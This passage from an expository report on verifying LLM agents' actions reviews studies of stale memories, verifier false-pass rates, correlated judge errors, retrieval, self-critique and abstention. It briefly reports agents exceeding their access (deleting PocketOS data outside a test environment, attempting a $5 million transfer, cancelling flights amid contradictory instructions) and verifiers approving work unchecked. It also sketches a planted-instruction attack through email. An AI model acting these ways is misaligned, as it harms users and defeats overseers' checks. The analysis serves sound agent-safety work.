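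A memory system could accidentally create this trap if it rewrites an old note and stamps it with today's date. It should record both when someone last observed the fact and when it last saved the note. Labelling each item with its source and time raised the 8B model's accuracy from 41% to 95% on a set of conflicting records, but the 0.6B model reached only 79%. Removing the stale item from the input brought all four models to at least 95%.

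### What agents leave unchecked

Agents often inherit more memories than they can check. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, gave agents six one-line memories and let them look up the sources of two. One memory recorded that a targeted discount had driven customers away and should not be used again. In half the runs, a later record had withdrawn the ban, but the memory hadn't changed. A competitor then cut its prices, which made the discount tempting.

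The agents ran on six models, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. They looked up the source of the ban in only 20% of runs. When Nakayashiki replaced the bad result and the ban with neutral text, the agents looked up the same memory in 67% of runs. Apparently, they checked the original less often because it read like a settled rule.

When the ban was out of date, the agents still obeyed it in 77% of the 150 runs. They looked up the ban in only 32 runs, and in all 32 they made the choice that the current record supported. In the other 118 runs, only two agents did. Nakayashiki then replaced one of each agent's two lookups with a lookup of the ban, and the number of choices that matched the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. Ten models from ten organisations showed the same pattern.

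The problem largely disappeared when agents could make more checks:

| Lookups allowed for six memories | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that looked up the ban | 5% | 17% | 42% | 89% |
| Expected from random choice | 17% | 33% | 50% | 67% |

With fewer than four lookups, the agents found the outdated ban less often than random choice would have. Four lookups covered two-thirds of their memories, but real agents may have thousands of memories and will rarely be able to check that large a share.

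Nakayashiki found that showing agents the date of the latest source record beside each memory didn't noticeably help, and telling them to prefer the oldest memories made no difference. But adding one sentence that told them to prefer memories that state a limit on one of the options raised the number of choices that matched the current record from 16 of 150 to all 150.

That perfect score depends on the scenario. Only three of the six memories stated a limit, and the stale one concerned the most tempting option. With a single lookup, agents that followed the instruction found the stale ban in 44% of runs, not far above the 33% expected from choosing at random among the three. The instruction directs agents to memories that matter for the decision, but it doesn't identify the stale ones. It would also miss outdated permissions such as Alice's, which can do more damage than outdated bans.

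### Why confidence is a poor guide

An agent could choose what to check by asking itself how sure it is. Song and Cai prove a limit on this strategy. Suppose the agent checks only beliefs whose stated uncertainty is above some threshold. Let E be the set of its wrong beliefs, and C the wrong beliefs whose uncertainty is at or below the threshold. The agent never checks anything in C, so the share of its wrong beliefs that it can find is at most

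1 − |C| / |E|

If an agent has ten wrong beliefs and feels sure of seven of them, it can find at most three, however many checks it makes. This follows almost directly from the definitions, so the practical question is how many wrong beliefs an agent feels sure of.

Wang and colleagues tested their AMV-Guard gate using the model's uncorrected stated confidence. The gate made no checks and let a harmful action through in 66% of cases. When they corrected the confidence estimates by fitting them to a tenth of their past cases, the figure fell to 3.4%. With a quarter or more of those cases, it fell to zero.

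*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) cites studies of what happens inside language models when they state a confidence. These studies found that the stated confidence reflects how committed a model is to its answer more than whether the answer is right. This may explain why a model can report high confidence in a stale belief, since it is likely to remain committed to a belief that once had good support.

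When models are given accurate probabilities, they can reason well about whether to check. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) tested the small model Qwen3-8B on a game in which one of three boxes holds a prize. The model can open a box immediately or check boxes first, but each check multiplies the prize by a known factor, such as 0.8. It should open a box immediately if its chance of being right is above that factor. With a factor of 0.8 and an 85% chance of being right, for example, opening the box is worth 0.85 of the prize on average, while checking first yields at most 0.8. The model followed the best strategy in 23% of games without the probabilities and 94% with them.

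Real tasks don't come with probabilities, so Ding and colleagues had to estimate them. On factual questions, the gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy averaged 62 percentage points. Fitting the confidence to past results cut the gap to 3 points, but giving the model the corrected numbers raised its average reward only from 0.283 to 0.293. In a task about reading data files, a similar method raised the reward of trained agents from 0.259 to 0.268.

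This kind of correction makes each stated confidence more accurate, but it is also of limited help in choosing between checks because it never ranks a less confident belief above a more confident one. If the agent is equally sure of two phone numbers and only one is stale, the correction gives both the same probability. To tell them apart, the agent has to base its estimate on other clues as well, like those AMV-Guard uses.

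### Which signals helped in practice

Song and Cai removed EnvProbe's four signals one at a time in their world of interdependent tools.

| Version | Beliefs right at the end |
|---|---|
| All four signals | 43.1% |
| Without importance to the task | 27.1% |
| Without relevance to the next action | 31.0% |
| Without time since the last check | 40.5% |
| Without stated uncertainty | 48.8% |
| Checks at regular intervals | 31.3% |

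Importance and relevance made the biggest difference, and age helped a little. The agent's beliefs became more accurate when it ignored its own uncertainty, but that variant completed fewer than half as many tasks. The steps used for checks may be only part of the reason. Removing a signal can only lower a belief's total, so with the same threshold for checking, the agent should tend to check less often.

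Two results call for caution, as does the age of the model, GPT-4o mini. Song and Cai counted no EnvProbe checks that corrected a wrong belief in this world, which is hard to reconcile with the improvement in accuracy. They attribute the zero count to a limitation in the scoring. In their other two worlds, where objects and routes can change without the agent acting, EnvProbe's lead over regular checks was only 3.8 points.

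Age is a weak signal of whether a belief is stale, partly because facts change at different speeds. Suppose a ticket price changes at random, on average every ten minutes, and an office address changes on average every ten years. A price the agent saw five minutes ago has a 39% chance of being out of date, while an address it saved a year ago has about a 10% chance. An agent that always checked its oldest belief would look up the address and trust the price. Age becomes useful when the agent also knows how quickly that kind of fact usually changes.

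### Starting from the action

An agent can work out all of these signals, except relevance to the next action, before it has decided what to do. Wang and colleagues argue that the agent has to start from the proposed action when deciding whether to check a memory. They distinguish memories that are merely related to the task, memories the action depends on, and memories where an error would change how much damage the action does. When an agent is about to send a text message, a note about the recipient's birthday may be related, but sending the message depends on the phone number.

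The experiment tested this by keeping an agent's memories the same and changing only the action. The memories covered a contact's number, the mobile connection, the Wi-Fi setting and the battery mode. The gate used the number and the connection when the action was sending a message, and the Wi-Fi setting and the battery mode when it was changing the Wi-Fi setting. In all 500 sets of memories, the gate checked when the facts behind the action were likely to be wrong and went ahead when they were likely to be right. This was an easy test because the tools' specifications listed most of the information the gate needed.

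The loss rule then determines whether a check is worthwhile. The stored shipping address has a recorded confidence of 0.72, which, if accurate, means a 28% chance that the address is wrong. Suppose a check is right 90% of the time and means a loss of 1, and declining to ship means a loss of 10. Under the rule, the agent should ship without checking if a wrong delivery would mean a loss below about 17, and check first if the loss would be between 17 and about 206. Above that, it should decline without checking, because the address would still have a 4% chance of being wrong even if a check confirmed it. The memory is the same in all three cases, so a score based on the memory alone could not give the right answer in each.

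In the test where only the size of the loss changed, Wang and colleagues also compared AMV-Guard with simpler ways of choosing checks. The table shows how often each method let a harmful action through.

| How the gate chose its checks | Medium loss | High loss | Average checking cost at high loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMV-Guard | 64.2% | 0% | 1.17 |
| AMV-Guard, ignoring the loss | 64.2% | 64.2% | 0.16 |
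| Age only | 66.4% | 66.4% | 0 |
| Uncertainty only | 28.2% | 28.2% | 1.57 |
| EnvProbe, adapted to this test | 45.0% | 45.0% | 1.00 |

At high stakes, AMV-Guard still completed as many safe actions as a gate that never checked. At medium stakes, it did much worse than the rule based on uncertainty, because it usually calculated that a check wasn't worth the effort. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the loss figures were right. If a designer sets them too low, the gate will skip checks that the people affected would have wanted.

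The age-based rule never triggered a check, so the result shows only that its threshold was useless in this test. The uncertainty-based rule triggered checks in every case, including those where a mistake hardly mattered, and still missed many errors.

A gate can also miss a fact that the action depends on, and that fact then goes unchecked, however high the stakes. Wang and colleagues tested the part of AMV-Guard that finds these facts, using tools, subject areas and styles of language that were new to it. It found 92% to 96% of the critical facts, but the gate let harmful actions through in 8% to 15% of cases.

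Dependency on the proposed action has the broadest support of the four signals, because it helped in experiments by three separate groups with different tasks and models. The evidence for consequence comes mainly from one group's simulations, but the shipping example shows why consequence matters. An agent needs to correct its stated confidence against past cases before relying on it. Age is mainly useful for estimating whether a given kind of fact has changed. An agent about to make a large payment should therefore look up the account number even if its stated confidence is high.

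## What a passed check establishes

An agent can look up an account number before a large payment, get a verifier's approval, and still pay the wrong account. The approval makes an error less likely, by an amount that can be calculated and that depends on both the agent and the verifier.

### The chance that a passed action is wrong

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 writes and 100 of them are wrong. Its verifier passes 20% of the wrong writes and rejects 5% of the right ones. Then 20 wrong writes and 855 right ones go ahead, so 2.3% of the writes that pass are wrong.

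In general, let p be the share of proposed actions that are wrong, b the false-pass rate (the share of wrong actions that the verifier passes), and a the share of right actions that it rejects. The chance that a passed action is wrong is

pb / [pb + (1 − p)(1 − a)]

In the example, the check lowers the chance of an error from 10% to 2.3%. That may be good enough for one write, but long tasks need many. If an agent makes 50 writes and each has an independent 2.3% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.977^50, or about 69%.

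How safe a passed action is depends on how often the agent's proposals are wrong, as well as on how many errors the verifier catches. With one verifier that catches four out of five errors, a passed action has a 0.2% chance of being wrong if 1% of the agent's proposals are wrong, and a 24% chance if 60% of them are.

Repeated attempts can weaken a check. Suppose the agent proposes the same wrong action after each rejection, and the verifier has an independent 20% chance of passing it each time. The chance that the action passes within four attempts is 1 − 0.8^4, or 59%. If this happened with every wrong action, about 6% of the actions that eventually passed would be wrong. A program can prevent this by storing rejected actions and refusing exact repeats.

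### The cost of rejecting right actions

A stricter verifier can also do damage by rejecting correct actions. *CAST* (Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an agent running on Qwen3-32B in four simulated customer-service settings, including a shop and an airline. A critic judged each action before it ran, and the agent revised the ones the critic rejected.

As the critic, the older model GPT-4.1 rejected about two-thirds of the right actions. Of all the actions it judged, 46.8% were right but rejected, and 24.0% were right and passed. The agent completed 22.8% of its tasks with this critic and 31.7% without one.

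Saeidi and colleagues then trained a much smaller critic, which rejected about 15% of correct actions. With this critic, the agent succeeded in 30.4% of single attempts, slightly less than without a critic. But its chance of completing the same task in all four attempts rose from 11.5% to 19.5%, so the trained critic made the agent more consistent.

A pass also becomes less informative when the verifier rejects more right actions, unless it rejects more wrong ones too. If the verifier in the first example rejected 66% of right actions and still passed 20% of wrong ones, 6.1% of the passed actions would be wrong, because far fewer right actions would pass.

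Average error rates can hide where a verifier fails. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests programs that language models write to check agents' work. In one batch of 222 programs, about a third rejected every test case for their task, including the correct ones. Those programs produced more than 93% of the false rejections. An agent would never pass the check on one of those tasks, but it would rarely be falsely rejected on most others.

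False passes may cluster in the same way. If they do, the 69% figure is too pessimistic for an agent that avoids the kinds of writes the verifier can't judge, and an agent that often makes them faces a much higher risk than the average suggests.

### What verifiers achieve in tests

*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) measured all the quantities in the formula in one setting. Six models acted as customer-service agents for a simulated shop. At the end of each task, the model that had done the work reviewed up to eight of the latest messages, without access to the shop's database, and accepted or rejected the result.

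The results were wrong in 137 of 229 finished tasks (p = 59.8%). The verifier rejected 83 of the wrong results and passed the other 54 (b = 39.4%). It also rejected 16 of the 92 right results (a = 17.4%). Of the 130 results that passed, 41.5% were therefore wrong. The verifier caught most of the errors, but the agents made so many that a pass was still weak evidence of success.

Zhang and colleagues report a much lower false-pass rate, 21%, but they count accepted mistakes as a share of all tasks, including those the agent got right. Comparing verifiers therefore requires knowing what each published rate is a share of. This check also ran after the agent had finished, so a rejection did not undo any mistaken refunds or cancellations. Its main advantage was that it added less than one cent to the cost of each task.

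Giving the verifier more information doesn't guarantee better verdicts. In *TeamBench*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) split tasks such as repairing software among three agents. A planner read the full requirements, an executor worked from a summary, and a verifier read the full requirements and evidence of what the executor had done. The researchers then checked the work with fixed test programs.

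The verifiers approved 49.4% of the work that failed those tests. The rate was 36% for GPT-5.4 Mini and 77% for Gemini 3 Flash. The overall rate excludes the many cases in which the verifier gave no verdict, and counting those as rejections lowers it to 22.3%. In the false approvals the researchers read, some verifiers had never opened the evidence and others had repeated the executor's claim to be finished. A program could catch the first fault by accepting a verdict only if the verifier had opened the relevant files.

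Inspecting the right evidence helps. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a verifier for agents that operate computer programs. The verifier inspects the application before deciding what to check. On OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, it passed 13.9% of failed runs, compared with 27.9% for a model that judges runs from images and text. However, it also failed to pass slightly more of the successful runs (28.7%, compared with 25.0%).

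Designers need many known errors to measure a false-pass rate. A verifier that misses 9.5% of errors would still catch all 30 deliberate errors in a test about one time in twenty. The answer key may also be wrong. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert re-examined 30 runs from a benchmark of web agents that seemed to be clear successes, and judged eight of them failures. In one, the agent had to find an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose one with a phone screenshot.

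### When verifiers make the same mistakes

A second verifier catches more errors only if it doesn't share all of the first one's blind spots. Suppose it has the same error rates as the verifier in the first example, its errors are independent, and a write must pass both. Four of the 100 wrong writes and 812 of the 900 right ones then pass. The chance that a passed write is wrong drops from 2.3% to about 0.5%, and the chance of at least one error in 50 writes drops from 69% to 22%. If the two verifiers have exactly the same blind spots, the second passes the same 20 wrong writes as the first.

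Language models often share errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. When the researchers used one model's answers to mark another's, shared wrong answers counted as correct.

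There is more recent evidence on models that work as judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted labels. They made ten judges by giving two different prompts to each of five small open models. On average, the errors of any two judges had a correlation of 0.21, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that they always err together. For n judges with average correlation ρ, the researchers estimate the equivalent number of independent judges as

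n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

By this measure, the ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones.

Stronger judges made fewer errors, but their errors overlapped more. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A majority vote of the three was right 93.3% of the time, while a majority vote of three independent judges with 92% accuracy would have been right about 98% of the time.

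These correlations can show roughly what a second verifier is worth. If two verifiers have the same false-pass rate b, and their errors on wrong actions have correlation ρ, the share of wrong actions that both pass is

b² + ρb(1 − b)

If each verifier passes 20% of wrong actions (b) and the correlation between their misses (ρ) is 0.56, 13% of wrong actions pass both. If their false rejections are equally correlated, 1.5% of the actions that pass both are wrong. The second verifier still helps, but much less than an independent one, which would reduce that share to 0.5%.

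The figure for agents could be higher or lower, because choosing between two responses differs from approving an action. Errors in the labels could also exaggerate the correlation between accurate judges, since these judges would all disagree with the same wrong label. Hossain and colleagues found that adding label errors made little difference, but they tested this on the ten small judges, which made many more mistakes of their own.

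Choosing very different models can make their errors more independent. The errors of a leading model and a small open model had a correlation of only 0.07. But the small models were also much less accurate, and the extra independence didn't make up for this in a panel that mixed both kinds, which was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the three strong judges alone.

Changing the type of judge may not remove shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and another kind of automatic judge made correlated errors, even when the researchers switched to more powerful versions. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) explains that looking for disagreement won't expose a mistake that models share and make consistently, because it leaves no contradiction to detect.

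A designer can make checks more independent by giving them different evidence. Two excellent models reading the same forged invoice could both approve the payment. Instead, one verifier could read the invoice while a fixed program compares the account number on it with the supplier's record in the accounting system.

### What a pass leaves open

A forged invoice is dangerous because it can pass a careful check. The amount matches the order, the supplier's name is right, and the account number on the payment matches the one on the invoice. The agent needs to check the account number against a source that the forger can't change and that doesn't come from the invoice. A database entry copied from the invoice would repeat the error.

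A source can mislead an agent without any forgery, as the wrongly dated notes in Hu and Ramachandran's tests did.

False-pass rates measured in ordinary tests may be far lower than the rates under attack. A forger who tries many messages can keep using the kind that gets through, so even a small weakness in the check can lead to many wrong payments.

An attacker may also plant an instruction instead of a false fact, such as an email telling the agent to forward the last three invoices to an outside auditor. If the invoices and the address both exist, checking them won't expose the attack. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) therefore requires an action to serve the user's request, not an instruction planted in something the agent reads. It also requires that the action have no unauthorised or undesired consequences and plausibly help to complete the task.

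An agent can misread a correct source. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) gave the small model Qwen2.5-7B a list of the actions available on each web page. In 32.6% of 2,071 steps, it chose an action that wasn't on the list. It often tried to use a search box that didn't exist, apparently because searching fitted its plan. Fixed code can catch this error by comparing the proposed action with the list. A misreading that depends on meaning, such as ACCORD's mistake about the crescent wrench, is harder to catch.

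Sometimes the agent never looks up the fact that matters, such as the third cancelled meeting that ACCORD missed. Oh and colleagues counted the lookups each verifier made that the agent hadn't. In failed tasks, ACCORD averaged 0.26 new lookups per check and BlackSwan 0.91. ACCORD approves when the evidence is inconclusive, so a pass may mean only that it found no evidence either way.

An agent can also leave out a necessary write. Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel a gym membership and its monthly payment. The agent cancels the membership, passes the check, and reports that it has finished. Every write it made was correct, but the payments continue because it never cancelled them.

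Oh and colleagues found that such omissions were the most common error for every agent they analysed. BlackSwan asks an extra question at the end of each task, but it rejected the final step in only 20.7% of the tasks that failed, and ACCORD did so in 1.8%. Not all of those failures involved omissions, but the low rates are a reason not to rely on a model's own review of what it has left undone. If the user's request contains a clear list, a program can compare each item with the final state of the system.

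An agent can have all the facts right and still misunderstand the goal. If a user asks it to "clear my Friday", it may cancel five meetings that the user wanted to move. The date, the meetings and the agent's permission to cancel them would all pass a check. In *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025) distinguish misunderstanding the goal from leaving out part of it, and suggest that an agent ask the user about vague requests. Misunderstood requests were also among the cases that Wang and colleagues left out of AMV-Guard's perfect score.

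Requirements can also get lost when agents pass work to one another. In 792 TeamBench runs, the planner's messages contained 79% of the critical terms from the requirements on average, but only 24% appeared in the executor's commands and their results. The executor may have used some requirements without repeating their exact words, so the real loss could be smaller. Kim, Kim and colleagues guarded against this loss by giving the verifier the original requirements, but their false-pass rate shows that a verifier can still fail to apply them.

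Finally, the right action can have effects nobody predicted. An agent might correct a price in a shared list to fix one customer's quote and change every other customer's quote too. A check of the new price passes because the price is correct. The trained critic in *CAST* can miss such effects because it evaluates the current action without modelling its later consequences. A preview can reveal unexpected effects if it covers everything the write will change, as Terraform's list of resources would have done for Grigorev. When no preview exists, the agent can try the write on a test copy or a single record before applying it more widely.

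The table lists the main kinds of error and what a check needs to catch them. It includes the check-to-use gap, since a fact can change even after a perfect check.

| Kind of error | Can a check catch it? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| The agent invented a fact or relies on an old one | Yes | The verifier looks up the current value in a reliable source |
| The fact changes after the check | Not with a separate check | The system tests the fact as part of the write |
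| The source is wrong or forged | Sometimes | The verifier uses a separate source that the forger can't change |
| Someone planted an instruction | Sometimes | The verifier compares the action with what the user asked for |
| The agent misreads a correct source | Often | Fixed code compares the values, or a verifier with different weaknesses reads the original |
| The agent never looks for the relevant fact | Sometimes | The verifier asks how the action could be wrong and searches beyond the agent's own results |
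| The agent never proposes a necessary action | Not by checking proposed writes | A check at the end compares the whole request with the final state |
| The agent misunderstands the goal | Sometimes | The verifier works from the user's own words, and the agent asks when they are ambiguous |
| The action has unexpected effects | Sometimes | A complete preview or a realistic test copy shows the effects before the write |

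## How checking compares with other ways of grounding an agent

A pre-action check examines one proposed write shortly before it runs. Some errors begin earlier, for example when an agent has never learned about a rule it should follow, and others show only afterwards. So designers also fetch documents before the model answers, have the model review its own work, train it to admit ignorance, let it act on a copy, keep a way to undo its actions, or have it ask the user. These methods use different sources of evidence, which largely determine the errors each can catch.

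### Retrieval

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of documents and adds the best matches, usually those closest in meaning to the question, to the prompt before the model answers. An agent can retrieve a company's refund policy this way before it proposes a refund. A verifier that checks only the customer's record would not find a policy rule that the agent had missed.

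Retrieved facts are only as current as the index, the searchable copy of the documents. *HoH* (2025) introduced the first large benchmark of the harm that outdated documents do, with 96,124 questions and 219,463 documents. A search by similarity can't filter out these documents, just as it can't filter out an agent's outdated memories. Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, found that sentences that contradicted a stored fact averaged 0.81 in similarity to it, while sentences that only repeated the fact averaged 0.80.

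Yadav's memory product, MemStrata, breaks simple facts into a subject, a relation and a value. When a new fact has the same subject and relation as an old one but a different value, ordinary code retires the old one so that searches no longer return it. Yadav tested this on facts that change, such as function names and software versions. When the model had to answer, it gave the old value 15% to 40% of the time with plain retrieval and 0% to 3% of the time with MemStrata. Having a language model re-rank the retrieved documents raised retrieval time from about 2 seconds to at least 16 and barely changed accuracy. The tests used only 20 to 30 simple, templated cases for each kind of fact, and ordinary prose is harder to break into these parts.

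In these tests, MemStrata treated the fact that arrived last as the current one. Under this rule, an outdated value still counts as current if the update never reaches the memory. An old document imported late could also replace a newer value, much as the old state file did in Grigorev's accident. Checking the live system avoids both problems.

Removing old facts matters because a model may use one even when the new one is also in its prompt. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two models four numbered statements per question and told them that later statements replaced earlier ones. When the statements were the latest fact and three unrelated ones, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. When the researchers swapped one unrelated statement for the old version of the fact, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, and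 every wrong answer was the old value.

The old values were often true in the real world and the new ones were invented, so the models may have relied on what they had learned in training. In one case, the old statement gave Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and the update changed the author to Thomas Kyd.

Some systems combine retrieval with a probe. *DynaRAG* (2026) calls a live data source when the documents it retrieved aren't sufficient to answer the question. This helps when the documents lack an answer, but an outdated document can seem sufficient, so the system may not make the call.

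### Self-critique without new evidence

A model can also review its own draft without looking anything up. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that this often made answers worse. GPT-4 solved 95.5% of a sample of school maths problems at first, 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two. It reached 97.5% when the researchers used the answer key to stop the review once an answer was right, but that method requires already knowing the answers.

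Suppose a model is right with probability a. Reviewing fixes a share f of its wrong answers and spoils a share s of its right ones. Accuracy improves only if

(1 − a)f > as

At GPT-4's starting accuracy, f has to be more than 21 times s. An accurate model therefore has to change its answers very rarely, or be very good at detecting the wrong ones.

Newer models are better at correcting their own answers on some tasks. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five of them on puzzles that ask for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Solutions to these puzzles are hard to find but easy to check, and reviewing its answers raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 75.6% to 93.6%. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained only 1.2 percentage points. It corrected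 wrong answers on 10.6% of the questions but changed correct answers to wrong ones on 9.3%.

Some reported gains from a second attempt have little to do with better reasoning. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) found that most of the large apparent gains in the models it tested disappeared after accounting for repaired formatting, where the second attempt put an answer into a form the marking program could read. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) concludes that asking a model to revise its own answer works like asking it for another answer, because the request supplies no new information.

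Models that use extended reasoning review their own work without being asked. According to *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), 22% to 35% of their self-corrections began with a suspicion and no explicit sign of an error, though many of these were false alarms. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that training models on more examples of reviews that corrected a mistake didn't make them better at correcting their own wrong answers. Better prompts may help, since *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that asking for a fuller review fixed 69.3% of cases where an earlier self-correction had failed.

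Self-critique is most useful to an agent when the context already contains everything needed to expose the error, as with a wrong sum or an instruction the agent didn't follow. It can't reveal that a customer's address changed this morning. In the ACCORD experiments, the same model did better with fresh evidence than when it only criticised its own proposals.

### Rewarding a model for admitting ignorance

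Most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing can then raise the score but never lower it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that hallucinations persist partly because developers optimise their models for such tests. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

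| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but if each wrong answer lost a point, it would score −51 on 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4.

The size of the penalty for a wrong answer determines how sure a model should be before it answers, as it did for the forecasts of ANTE's coding agent. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and declining earns 0, the model should answer only if its chance of being right is above L / (1 + L). If L is 3, that threshold is 75%.

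A model can follow this rule only if it knows the penalty. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the argument, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) propose stating the penalty in each question. They tested four leading models from 2025 with a simple safeguard, in which the model answered twice and declined to answer if it judged the two answers inconsistent. With no scoring rule stated, the safeguard cut GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have rejected it. With one point deducted for each error, the same answers averaged 0.28 points per question with the safeguard and 0.05 without it.

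Stating the penalty didn't make the models cautious enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question.

Developers can also train models to abstain. *KARL* (2026) rewarded models for declining to answer questions beyond their knowledge. On one set of factual questions, this cut the hallucination rate of Llama-3.1-8B by 38.6% and slightly improved its accuracy. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that the size of the reward controls the trade-off between fewer wrong answers and more right ones.

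Agents sometimes need to abstain from acting, as well as from answering. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated systems. The agent should complete one version of the task in each pair. The other version has a single change, such as a missing detail or two records that disagree, and the agent should refuse or ask a question. It passes only if it handles both versions correctly.

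On AgentAbstain, the best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should complete and 59.1% of those they should not. They were no better at abstaining when the task would change something than when it only required a report. When the reason to stop appeared during the work, agents had already seen it in 74% of the cases they failed. Many of these failures therefore came from not using evidence the agent already had. A check before the write might correct this, but there seems to be no published test of such checks on AgentAbstain.

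Abstention can stop an agent that lacks a tool or has received contradictory instructions, even if the agent never proposes a write for a verifier to check. But abstention doesn't supply missing facts, and it gives little protection against an outdated belief that the agent still holds confidently.

### What the hallucination theorems rule out

Kalai and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the errors of a model that has only learned to predict text. They imagine using the model to sort an equal mixture of valid statements and random errors. Its own rate of false statements must then be at least

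2 × sorting error − |V| / |E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| is the number of wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration in the model's probabilities, and ordinary text prediction tends to keep it small.

A model can't work out a person's birthday from other people's birthdays, so it can't tell true dates from false ones unless it has seen them. Researchers have shown that, in a simplified setting, the hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

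This limit applies to a model answering from memory before any further training, not to an agent that looks up the date. OpenAI also rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can decline to answer.

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, treats a model's internal components as bidders in an auction, each using partial knowledge to influence the answer. Karpowicz proves that when all the components compete over a fact they hold in common, no way of combining them can meet four conditions at once: the components report their knowledge truthfully, the answer carries no more confidence than they supplied, every relevant component contributes, and the answer is the best their knowledge allows.

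As a rough example, if two components each give odds of 4 to 1 for an answer, combining them as independent evidence gives odds of 16 to 1, or 94% confidence. That is too high if both components rely on the same fact, because they are then no more independent than repeated readings from a faulty thermometer.

The theorem is narrower than the title suggests. The main version assumes that each component's knowledge is private and statistically independent, which Karpowicz calls restrictive because the parts of a real model share signals. Two other versions drop this assumption but each measure confidence differently. In the version closest to a real model, the amount of excess confidence depends on how one divides the model into components, even though the answer stays the same. Karpowicz hasn't tested the theorems on real models.

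The theorem also doesn't show that any answer must be false, since an overconfident answer can be right. Nor does it rule out using outside evidence. Karpowicz shows that, under some conditions, a program can check whether an answer goes beyond what a given body of evidence implies. An answer that passes this check is supported by the evidence, but it can still be false if the evidence is wrong, as when a refund matches an incorrect customer record.

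### Acting on a copy or with an undo

A sandbox is an isolated copy of a system in which an agent can act without affecting the real one. The agent makes its change there, and the change goes to the live system only after a person or program has inspected the result. Developers can also use one to watch how an agent behaves before giving it real access. In one AgentAbstain task, three models tried to send a $5 million bank transfer, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account held too little money.

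A sandbox protects the live system only if the agent's access is limited to the sandbox. The agent that deleted PocketOS's data had been working in a test environment, but it could also delete an important volume outside it. A sandbox's copy of live data also goes out of date, as a retrieval index does. A refund that works on this morning's copy of the orders may duplicate one that a colleague made at noon.

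An undo repairs the live system after a mistake. Either a program saves the earlier state and restores it, or the agent takes a second action that reverses the first. This can fix errors that no check anticipated, but someone has to notice the mistake first. Restoring a whole database can also erase other people's work. If a shop restored that morning's backup to remove one bad refund, it would lose every order placed since the backup.

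Some actions can't be undone. People can't unread an email or a leaked password, and a bank may be unable to recover money that the recipient has already withdrawn. An airline can't restore a cancelled seat once someone else has booked it. In AgentAbstain, seven models cancelled a flight before flagging contradictory instructions for rebooking it. An agent has to check the facts before taking such actions. No study seems to compare undo with pre-action checks on the same tasks, so the choice between them depends mostly on how much time and money the repair would take and how reliable it would be.

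### Asking the user

When an instruction is ambiguous, as when a report is meant for one of two Sams, only the user can settle what it means. Agents are still poor at recognising such cases, and the best model passed only 53.3% of AgentAbstain's pairs with an ambiguous action. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a small model to decline unclear or unanswerable questions and then explain what is missing, which is more useful to a user than a refusal alone.

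Each question takes some of the user's attention, so an agent shouldn't ask about everything. In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, the Battleship experiment, the program applies a version of the loss rule by asking a question only if the expected chance of a hit after the answer, allowing for the delay, is higher than the chance of a hit now. Without this kind of calculation, 18.5% of Llama-4-Scout's questions and 14.6% of GPT-4o's could not have produced any new information.

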